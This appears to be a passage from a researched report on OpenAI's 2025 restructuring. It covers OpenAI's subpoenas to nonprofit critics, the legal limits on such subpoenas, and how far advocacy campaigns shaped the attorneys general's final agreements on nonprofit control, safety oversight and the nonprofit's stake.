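The first answer improved between August and October, but probably not because of the letter. Not For Private Gain wrote after the closing that the attorneys general, who had been negotiating with OpenAI for months, had required most of the improvements. The letter may have helped the attorneys general by showing that people outside California's charities cared about the result. However, OpenAI did not become much more open. Not For Private Gain (2026) was still complaining in September 2026 that the public could not see important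 information.

### What the archives were good for

Public Citizen and the Midas Project gave officials names, dates and documents that their staff could check. A petition shows how many people are angry, which is useful to an elected attorney general but doesn't help much with a case. The groups' records also remain useful after a campaign ends. Weissman's letter about Helion was still public almost two years later, when the House committee began asking about similar conflicts.

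But a collection of complaints is a poor guide to how an organization usually behaves. Johnston and his colleagues set out to gather "documented concerns", so they had no reason to look for promises OpenAI had kept. The number of sources can also mislead. The front page quoted three former OpenAI leaders who doubted Altman or the company's priorities, but two of the quotations, from Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, came from the same article by Karen Hao in *The Atlantic*. Hao may well have been right, but a single error in her reporting could have affected both quotations.

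Groups also made mistakes when summarizing one another's evidence. Toner said on a podcast that OpenAI's board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. When Weissman repeated this in a June 2024 letter, he called the product "ChatGPT 3.0", which did not exist, and EyesOnOpenAI called it GPT-2 in its petition the next year. In September 2025 Weissman was still quoting an early version of the nonprofit's mission, five years after OpenAI had replaced it. None of these errors changes the argument much, but OpenAI's lawyers could use them to make the critics look careless.

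The watchdogs' more serious limit was that they had only leaked information and what OpenAI chose to publish. In January 2024, Weissman could not tell what share of the business the nonprofit owned, or whether Microsoft's new observer sat on the charity's board or the company's. An attorney general could order OpenAI to answer. A party to a lawsuit can also demand documents, and the 2026 trial brought out executives' outside interests in sworn testimony. Feedbagel's *Nonprofits That Lobbied to Regulate OpenAI Face Legal Subpoenas* recounts how OpenAI, as a defendant in Musk's case, used the same power to subpoena the Midas Project.

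## Why did OpenAI subpoena its critics, and what followed?

By October 2025, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring. The subpoenas were part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit, and its lawyers suspected him of paying some of the critics. They asked the groups about Musk, but also about every other donor, a California AI safety bill, and OpenAI's own governance. The two attorneys general were still deciding whether to accept the restructuring.

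### How a lawsuit can reach outsiders

In a US federal lawsuit, either side can use a subpoena to demand documents from people and groups outside the case. A lawyer can sign it without a judge's approval. The recipient can comply, negotiate, or object in writing, usually within 14 days. A recipient who objects can withhold the disputed documents unless the side that sent the subpoena gets a court order for them. The recipient can also go to a judge first and ask to have the subpoena quashed, or canceled.

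The documents a subpoena demands must be relevant to a claim or defense in the lawsuit. This requirement is easy to meet, because a document can be relevant without proving anything on its own. But the demand must also be proportionate to the needs of the case, and lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid placing an undue burden on outsiders. *Order on Motion to Quash* (2026), a federal court order in an unrelated case, restates that judges have broad discretion in these disputes. Judges can also suspend a subpoena while they decide.

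Advocacy groups have extra protection under the First Amendment, because people may stop joining or funding a group if its opponents can find out who they are. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership lists. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. (The attorney general who lost that case was Rob Bonta.)

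The closest precedent for OpenAI's critics is probably *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision. The court let the campaign for California's same-sex marriage ban withhold internal messages from couples suing to overturn the ban. Under *Perry*, a group must first show that handing over the documents would probably discourage people from joining it or speaking freely. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, that its request is narrow, and that it can't get the information elsewhere.

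A question about whether Musk had given a group money would have a fair chance of passing this test, but a demand for the name of every donor probably would not pass.

### Seven nonprofits

The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September 2025. In a Verge article a month later, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, Field (2025) counted at least seven recipients. Five had already opposed the restructuring: the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, the Midas Project, CANI, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which employs Not for Private Gain co-organizer Tyler Whitmer. The others were Ekō, which runs online petitions against corporations, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on risks from powerful technologies.

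Encode had three full-time employees. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. Encode's went to its corporate address, but a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. OpenAI later said that its law firm had used its standard delivery company, that deputies often do this work part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

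Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, was in California on August 19 when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. The man worked for a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI by email, one for him and one for his organization. OpenAI also served FLI's president, Max Tegmark, in August, and FLI itself on October 2.

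### What OpenAI asked for

At first the demands sounded fairly limited. The Standard described questions about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and Calvin said they were easy to answer because no such documents existed. On October 10, after California's governor had signed the AI safety bill, Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had also asked for his private messages about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by publishing the full list of requests. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the list.

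| What OpenAI wanted from Encode and Calvin | Limited to Musk, his bid or other named parties? |
|---|---|
| Any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or FLI over OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| Messages exchanged with them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| Actual or possible donations, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
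| Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| Everything about the AI safety bill, SB 53 | No |
| Any part Musk played in the open letter of August 2025 | Yes |
| Musk's bid of February 2025, or any other bid for OpenAI | Mostly |

SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers at those companies. OpenAI requested "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". The request would have included messages Encode sent to legislators while they were debating the bill.

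OpenAI had its own interest in the bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other big developers from important parts of the law. Kwon wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill and had only commented on how to make it consistent with other standards. Either way, Encode's messages would have shown OpenAI how the other side was lobbying.

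OpenAI made similar requests of the other groups. It asked the Midas Project to disclose all its funding sources and hand over everything it had about OpenAI's structure and investors. Johnston wrote that to comply he would in effect have had to name everyone he had discussed the restructuring with, including reporters, congressional staff and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI reportedly sent LASST requests about two other California bills, AB 501 and SB 1047, the latter an AI safety bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

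Some of these documents could have exposed people who had trusted the groups. Johnston had talked confidentially with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, and the organizers of the August letter held private information about its signatories. Encode had probably also heard from people at OpenAI about a bill that protects whistleblowers.

A judge can order that only the lawyers see sensitive documents and that they use them only in the lawsuit. Such an order would have protected the San Francisco Foundation less than usual, because Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz represented OpenAI against Musk and had also signed OpenAI's reply to EyesOnOpenAI's petition. The foundation's strategy documents could still have gone to lawyers who were arguing against its coalition before the attorney general.

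### Kwon's defense

Kwon argued that OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to damage it for his own financial benefit. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organizations ran campaigns supporting his opposition to the restructuring, and that some of them were "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project". According to Kwon, Encode had gone further by filing a brief on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding. He thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk and said this raised "legitimate questions about what is going on".

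He also called subpoenas a routine step that doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. On the SB 53 request, he wrote that asking for "all" documents is standard and that the two sides' lawyers then negotiate a narrower request.

If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the restructuring, that would have supported OpenAI's counterclaims that he was harassing it, and the attorneys general might have read the groups' letters differently.

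Kwon's argument from timing is much weaker. Most of the critics appeared after Musk first sued in February 2024, but they also appeared after OpenAI announced its plan in December 2024, which gave them something to oppose. Public Citizen had complained to Bonta seven weeks before Musk's first lawsuit. Encode was founded in 2020, and the San Francisco Foundation in 1948. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT, pointed out that most people who work on AI safety were skeptical of OpenAI's conversion, so a safety group's support for that part of Musk's case needed no special explanation.

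OpenAI's SB 53 request asked for documents about the bill "including" any that involved Musk, so it covered Encode's work on the bill whether or not he had anything to do with it. That was a bigger problem than the word "all." Kwon was right that lawyers often start with broad demands and settle for less, but negotiating a request down takes a lawyer, and a group with one employee may not have one.

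Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, gave a broader reason. She says in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". The concern was reasonable, since Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded FLI and led an early investment round in Anthropic. But Anthropic was not part of Musk's lawsuit, and a company has no general right to know who funds its critics. O'Leary's reason may explain why OpenAI asked for every donor, but it makes the requests harder to justify as preparation for the Musk case.

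### How strong was the link to Musk?

The most useful legal analysis came from Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI. He had collaborated with several of the subpoena recipients on the Not for Private Gain letter, so he was not neutral. He accepted that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to ask outsiders about harassment by Musk if it had some basis for asking and kept its requests narrow. But OpenAI did not mention payments to charities when it listed Musk's methods in the opening summary of those counterclaims.

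How good a basis OpenAI had for asking depends on the group.

FLI had the clearest connection to Musk. He gave it $10 million in 2015, and in 2023 it organized the open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI, which OpenAI saw as his attempt to catch up. The ten-year-old gift made it reasonable to ask whether Musk had paid for criticism of the restructuring, but it is not evidence that he did.

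Encode had entered the case, though only as a friend of the court. Page wrote that nonprofits do this all the time and that subpoenaing them for it was "HIGHLY unusual". He added that OpenAI could have learned who funded the brief from its funding statement. This is mostly convincing, but the statement was about the brief, and Musk could still have supported Encode's general budget. A narrow question about his donations therefore seems fair. Even thezvi, who called the subpoenas "paranoid lawfare", accepted that request as "relatively well-scoped".

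Page noted that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs in the case. This omits LASST's indirect link to the case through Whitmer, who had signed Encode's brief as Encode's lawyer. That link might justify asking LASST who had paid for his work on the brief, but it has nothing to do with SB 1047, a bill that Newsom had vetoed three months before Encode filed.

The public had the most reason to question CANI's funding, because the group revealed little about its leaders or donors. But that secrecy is not evidence of a connection to Musk in particular.

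OpenAI's case was weaker for the other three. Representatives of the San Francisco Foundation had met with OpenAI months earlier and told the company they had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI didn't have to believe them, but it has published no reason to doubt them.

Johnston said the Midas Project's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the year before, so if Musk was funding it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". A filing for 2024 would not show who paid for the group's work in 2025, but *The OpenAI Files* stated that no competitor had. Ekō's known connection to the dispute was a petition asking people to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

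The three unlimited requests are hard to defend, even for FLI and Encode. What Encode told a legislator about whistleblowers has no bearing on whether Musk harassed OpenAI. OpenAI also had a better source of evidence about any payments. Because Musk was a party to the lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers could demand his financial records and question the man who managed his money. Under *Perry*, the availability of that evidence alone might have defeated a demand for a group's whole donor list.

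### Dissent at OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's thread the same day. Writing in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with what was already public. He wrote that OpenAI could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

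Achiam compared the episode to the exit agreements that had threatened departing employees' equity. He recalled that OpenAI had recognized that mistake and fixed it quickly. This time Kwon defended the company's actions, first in Encode's case and then in the Midas Project's.

Two people who had left OpenAI also objected. Helen Toner, the former board member, criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work", but praised some of OpenAI's safety research. Steven Adler, one of the twelve former employees who had tried to file a brief in Musk's case, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

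Outside experts mostly agreed with the recipients. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the groups' funding was relevant to the lawsuit, because the links to Musk were so speculative. He thought such demands might be appropriate between two giant companies but were "really oppressive" for nonprofits. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. He also compared the subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticized X.

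The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was "extremely hyperbolic" to call the tactics scorched-earth.

Calvin and Johnston believed that OpenAI wanted to intimidate them. Lee suggested that OpenAI might instead have hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right. A lawyer concerned only with the Musk lawsuit had little reason to ask about state bills, so those requests suggest that someone was also thinking about policy. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have subpoenaed every critic. The Tech Oversight Project, which co-published *The OpenAI Files*, had not reported receiving a subpoena by late October.

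### What the court did and what OpenAI learned

No judge appears to have ruled on any of the subpoenas to the seven nonprofits. Encode objected in writing and said it would not hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon described civil exchanges between the lawyers, in which Calvin's side denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. He wrote that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but that discovery had closed and the matter was over.

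OpenAI could have asked a judge to enforce the demands but apparently chose not to. It may have expected to lose, or decided the documents weren't worth a public fight with small charities. Johnston also didn't produce everything OpenAI had asked for, after lawyers told him the requests were unreasonable. None of the seven is known to have given OpenAI a full list of its donors.

A judge did reprimand OpenAI over its demands for evidence, as Calvin and thezvi both wrote, but in a different dispute. The court had allowed OpenAI to look for evidence about Musk's bid, and in August 2025 a judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Musk's lawyers had complained that this "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, Malay Mail (2025) reported. By August 29 a magistrate judge had paused that search,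 Koenig reported.

That ruling removed much of the justification for asking the nonprofits about the bid, though it did not cancel the subpoenas they had received. It also suggests that Encode or the Midas Project would have had a sympathetic judge. OpenAI still served FLI five weeks later.

By the end of the 2026 trial, no public evidence seems to have emerged that Musk had funded any of the seven groups' campaigns against the restructuring. After the verdict, OpenAI published *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a page where it accuses him of running a smear campaign through "intermediaries" and of coordinating with Zuckerberg, but names none of the subpoenaed nonprofits. If OpenAI had found proof that Musk paid one of them, it would very probably have included it.

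OpenAI made the accusation and had access to Musk's own documents, so the lack of evidence counts against its claim. But this does not prove that Musk gave the groups nothing. The jury considered only whether he had sued too late, the court has not tried OpenAI's counterclaims, and several groups never shared their files.

### The complaint against CANI

OpenAI also tried to learn more about CANI through a state agency. In July 2025 it complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission that CANI had broken California's lobbying laws, and alleged a connection to Musk. California requires groups that spend $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence legislation to report the spending, and CANI had backed AB 501 that spring.

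This was a more appropriate method than the subpoenas. The public has a legitimate interest in who pays for lobbying, and an independent agency would decide what CANI had to disclose. OpenAI might still not have learned what it most wanted to know, because lobbying reports mainly cover what a group spends, not who funds it.

The commission does not appear to have announced a finding against CANI. The group kept campaigning after the complaint and sponsored Poornima Ramarao's ballot initiative that December. OpenAI went back to the commission in early 2026 with its complaint about Alexander Oldham.

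### What the subpoenas cost

Searching for documents to answer a subpoena can cost a small group more than it earns. If a group has 10,000 emails and texts that mention OpenAI, and a lawyer who charges $400 an hour can check 50 an hour, the review would cost $80,000. That is more than the Midas Project's income in the year before its subpoena. Grimmelmann said fighting the demand in court might have been just as expensive.

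The groups that have described their costs fared better than that. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He still called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life". The subpoenas also took up time in the last months before the attorneys general decided, although no group has published an estimate of how much work it lost.

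When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Without insurance, he might have to pay for his own defense if a company sued over something he published, which could make him more cautious even if OpenAI never contacts him again.

Some recipients still spoke publicly about the subpoenas, and Calvin's thread went viral. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* shows how some of the press treated OpenAI's suspicions. It is much harder to know how many donors, employees or smaller charities decided to stay out of the dispute after seeing what happened to Encode.

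Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, called the subpoena "clearly a fishing expedition" into her foundation's strategy and "a bit of a distraction technique". She complained that people were reading about subpoenas instead of the charitable assets her coalition wanted Bonta to protect.

The subpoenas were still worrying charity leaders in 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The OpenAI nonprofit was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and one of the parties that had countersued him. Other charities were therefore dealing with a potential funder whose lawyers had recently demanded the names of its critics' donors.

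## How much did the campaigns change the outcome?

While OpenAI's lawyers were asking nonprofits for their files in the summer and fall of 2025, the company was negotiating the final terms of its restructuring with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It had already given way on May 5, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. On October 28, the attorneys general accepted a deal with many conditions that the December 2024 plan had lacked.

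Opponents had asked for several of these changes, but the state attorneys general, Musk and investors were pressing OpenAI at the same time. The attorneys general forced most of the changes. The campaigns probably helped them insist on better terms, though neither attorney general appears to have publicly credited a particular petition or letter.

### The reversal of May 5

OpenAI said it kept the nonprofit in control because it had heard from civic leaders and talked with the attorneys general. The next day, Fortune (2025) wrote more bluntly that OpenAI had "backed down."

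OpenAI did not name the civic leaders. It may have meant the heads of EyesOnOpenAI, who had met OpenAI's executives, or the commissioners it had appointed three weeks earlier to advise on philanthropy. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta the same two reasons in their reply to the coalition's petition. They added that the commission had asked every petitioner how the nonprofit could help in fields such as health and education. So OpenAI may have listened to the coalition mainly about how to spend the money, although the coalition wanted to discuss who controlled it.

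The Delaware Department of Justice later wrote that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. It did not mention civic leaders, petitions or open letters. Jennings had an interest in taking the credit, but her version is plausible because OpenAI could ignore a petition much more easily than a lawsuit by Delaware.

OpenAI may also have given up less than the headlines suggested. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, and Altman said it worked well enough for investors to keep funding the company. Lovely reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that SoftBank's finance chief told analysts "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective.

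Both statements could be true, because Taylor was talking about who would choose the directors, while SoftBank cared mostly about its shares. The new plan could therefore be close to the old structure without making much difference to SoftBank, which had agreed to invest while the December plan still stood. Under the new plan, the nonprofit kept its votes and investors still got ordinary stock with no cap on profits. OpenAI therefore conceded fairly little by accepting nonprofit control, at least in the form it first offered.

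### Who else was pressing OpenAI?

Jennings began her review in October 2024, six months before EyesOnOpenAI's petition and Not for Private Gain's open letter. In her first letter to OpenAI, she asked to see the terms of any conversion before it happened, Axios reported. She also wrote that the nonprofit's beneficiaries had an interest in keeping charitable assets from going to private interests "without due consideration". She had evidently found the central problem before most of the campaigns began.

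California's starting date is less clear. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta wrote that his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half", which would mean it started around April 2024. He was probably rounding, because he described an investigation of OpenAI's restructuring plan and OpenAI had no public plan that April. If the investigation did start then, Public Citizen might have helped to start it, because its first letter came about three months earlier. The petition came a year later.

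The later campaigns could still have affected the outcome, even though the reviews had already begun. An attorney general can open a review, decide that the price is fair and let the deal through. The petition and the open letter arrived while both offices were still deciding what to demand.

Musk's lawsuit added to the pressure on OpenAI. By May 1, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had offered an early trial on his charitable trust claim and let his fraud claims continue. The suit also gave OpenAI a reason to keep the nonprofit in control, since it could then more easily argue that it had not abandoned its charity. Bonta did not treat Musk as an ally, though, and had refused in April to let him sue on the state's behalf.

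Musk's $97.4 billion bid may have mattered more than his lawsuit. One week after the bid, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover, according to a footnote in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). An investor who buys a large block of shares can't easily replace the company's directors if only the nonprofit can appoint them.

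This is probably the best evidence against giving the April campaigns most of the credit. Almost two months before the petition, OpenAI was already considering, for its own reasons, something like the control it announced in May. However, the *Financial Times* described an idea that OpenAI had not yet decided to adopt. Jennings, Bonta, Encode and the coalition had all raised objections by then, so the takeover threat may not have been OpenAI's only reason.

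OpenAI also faced pressure from investors, who wanted it to change its structure. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and that the money OpenAI did raise depended on changing it soon. Lovely pointed out that Bloomberg had described the October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than OpenAI wanted. These accounts could both be true, because a round can be oversubscribed even if some investors decline to take part.

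According to McKay's *OpenAI Reverses Course on Corporate Structure, Will Keep Nonprofit Control*, some of the investors in that round could reclaim their $6.6 billion or earn 9% interest if they were unhappy with the outcome. The interest would be about $600 million a year. SoftBank could also cut its second payment by $20 billion if OpenAI missed its deadline.

These deadlines can't explain why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, which investors had disliked, but they help explain why it compromised. A legal fight with two states could have lasted years, and OpenAI had until about the end of 2025. The states' ability to cause a delay therefore gave them a lot of power over the company, even with an uncertain legal case.

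The campaigns gave the attorneys general more reason to use that power. Both hold elected office, and by late April 2025 they had heard from unions, dozens of charities, former OpenAI staff and three Nobel laureates. Allowing the December plan would have been hard to defend to them. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain told 80,000 Hours that public advocacy had put "wind at their back" against a rich opponent. Whitmer helped lead that advocacy, so he is not neutral, but his account plausibly explains how a letter with no legal force could affect a negotiation.

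### What the 2025 agreements require

The talks continued for almost six months after the reversal. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that the PBC's governing documents would require the mission to guide safety decisions. OpenAI signed California's agreement on October 27, and Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection the next day. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions.

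Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors of OpenAI Group PBC to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

Suppose OpenAI expects a new model to earn $5 billion in its first year, but testers find that it could help criminals shut down hospital computers. When deciding whether to release it, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $5 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the money. They can still balance profit against the mission when deciding what to charge for the model or whether to lobby against a safety law.

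It is not always obvious whether a board is making a safety decision. Cutting a month of testing to meet a launch date could be a safety decision or a scheduling one. The agreement does not fully define safety decisions, but its safety rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does in its official role. The committee can therefore probably bring a disputed question under the stricter rule by taking it up.

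The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions.

The committee already had the power to halt releases before October, since the agreement states that it "has and will continue to have" that power. The states ensured that the committee would stay with the nonprofit and keep its authority. Under the December plan, the company would have run its own operations, and the nonprofit had no evident way to stop a release. Part of the committee's authority comes from a board document of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published when the deal closed.

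The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who leads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. Whitmer doubted that the committee's four part-time members would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions of dollars.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove a director only with two thirds of the votes, and they can't remove more than a third of the board within 12 months.

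According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share has one vote, shareholders would need about 90% of the votes outside the Foundation to remove a director it supports. They could not do this without Microsoft, since the employees and other investors hold only 47%. This protection will weaken if OpenAI sells new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

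The bigger problem is that the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. When the deal closed, seven of its eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI wrote that this would avoid "fragmented governance". The states required a second director to leave the company's board within a year and required annual training on the two boards' different duties. In October 2026, the critics' *OpenAI Report Card* still described the overlap as a structural conflict of interest.

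**The Charter.** Delaware said the company had committed to using the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's slightly weaker wording requires the company to "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use". Not For Private Gain treated this as adopting the Charter, including its stop-and-assist promise, but acknowledged that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

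**Reports, meetings and notice.** These terms give the attorneys general a continuing role:

- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the states quarterly, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a cut in its own special rights. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state.
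- Bonta can hire experts to review such a change, at the Foundation's expense.

The notice gives a state time to object but no power to veto. Three weeks is very little time to analyze a large merger, though a notice counts only once it includes all the important facts.

California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to it, so EyesOnOpenAI probably could not enforce it. Bonta also kept his other legal powers, and he has since sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, as the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced in November 2026.

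### Which demands succeeded?

The campaigns did not all want the same things, so the fourth column of the table combines their demands.

| Feature | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Campaigns' demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | No | In all decisions, written into the certificate | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power | Manages the business | Votes as a minority shareholder | At least its old powers | Appoints and removes directors, can halt releases |
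| State oversight | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the business | As strong as before | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the 2025 agreements |
| Board independence | Majority independent | Not mentioned | Independent of OpenAI's managers and investors | Majority independent, but the boards mostly overlap |
| Control of AGI | Nonprofit | Not mentioned | Nonprofit | Company, with a safety check |
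| Stop-and-assist promise | In the Charter | Not mentioned | Keep it | In the Charter, not the certificate |
| Profits above the caps | Nonprofit | Not mentioned | Nonprofit, or payment for their loss | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2% | Reportedly $30 billion | Independent valuation, at least $97.4 billion | $130 billion and a warrant |

The result improves on the December plan on most points, but falls short of the 2019 structure on most points about power. The campaigns did best on demands about safety or the nonprofit's votes, and lost on demands that would have limited what investors could earn.

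The largest loss is probably the nonprofit's power to decide what to do with AGI. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that under the new terms, the company can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights last until 2032. The Safety and Security Committee could stop the release of a dangerous system, but its powers probably do not help if the system is safe and only rich customers can afford it.

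Not For Private Gain called this a "poignant loss" but recognized that nonprofit control of AGI might be hard to combine with selling shares to the public. Investors would pay much less for a company that might have to give its most valuable product to a charity. The attorneys general would therefore have had to risk the whole deal to win this point, and they evidently decided not to.

### Was 26% a good price?

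OpenAI never published a figure for the nonprofit's stake under the December plan. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about $30 billion was under discussion. Not For Private Gain compared this rumor with two valuations of the company, one from October 2024 and one that OpenAI was reportedly seeking that January:

- $30 billion ÷ $157 billion = about 19%
- $30 billion ÷ $340 billion = about 9%

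The nonprofit's final stake was 26% of a company worth about $500 billion, or $130 billion. At that valuation, 9% would have been worth about $44 billion and 19% about $96 billion, so the nonprofit gained between about $35 billion and $86 billion. The 9% figure seems the fairer comparison because it is based on the $340 billion valuation, which was current when the rumor appeared. But $30 billion may have been only an opening offer that OpenAI would have raised without any campaign.

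EyesOnOpenAI had asked for an independent valuation, and Delaware hired its own bankers. California's agreement depends on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. In September, OpenAI announced a stake of more than $100 billion, just above Musk's $97.4 billion bid in February. That could be a coincidence, because OpenAI had become much more valuable since then. Still, the bankers and the bid are more likely explanations for the higher stake than the petition, which used Musk's figure.

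Whether $130 billion was enough depends on what the nonprofit gave up. It reportedly had a stake of only about 2%, plus everything above investors' profit caps. Suppose the caps would have let investors take $3 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually pays out $1 trillion in profits, the nonprofit would get about $20 billion under the old arrangement and $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $7 trillion under the old arrangement and $2.6 trillion under the new one, not counting the warrant.

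The $3 trillion figure is invented, since OpenAI never disclosed the details of its current caps, but the example shows the trade the nonprofit made. The nonprofit will do much better if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, and may do much worse if AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history.

The warrant might make up some of the difference. It gives the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. OpenAI described the additional equity as "significant" but did not say how many shares, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the warrant replaces most of what the caps promised or almost none of it.

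Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would encourage the Foundation to favor speed over caution when deciding whether to release a model. The concern is reasonable, but OpenAI's description of the warrant makes it somewhat less serious. The number of shares the Foundation receives depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so rushing out a product that later caused a disaster would not help the Foundation. Its ordinary stake already creates a similar incentive, since every 1% rise in the share price adds about $1.3 billion to the stake's value.

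### Did officials use the campaigns' arguments?

If the campaigns shaped the agreements, some terms should match what they asked for more closely than chance or ordinary legal practice would explain.

The rule on safety decisions is the closest match between what the campaigns requested and what the states obtained. On May 12, 2025, Not for Private Gain asked the states to require a duty in the company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests. Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers were still telling Bonta that directors would balance the mission against other interests. By September OpenAI had accepted that the mission must guide safety decisions, and in October the certificate gained a rule that directors consider only the mission in those decisions. The states got the duty into the certificate, as the group had asked, but only for safety decisions.

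But Jennings's office wrote that the primacy of the safety mission had been one of its concerns since the start of its review, along with nonprofit control and fair treatment of the nonprofit. Her lawyers would also have thought of the certificate without an advocacy group, since it is the obvious place to change directors' duties under Delaware law. The match is therefore moderate evidence of influence. Not for Private Gain may have supplied the idea, or may only have made it easier for the states to insist on something they already wanted.

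The power to remove directors is a weaker match, because OpenAI's lawyers confirmed it only three days after the same letter. Three days is very little time to change a plan of this size, so OpenAI had probably decided before the letter, especially if it had been considering extra votes for the nonprofit since February.

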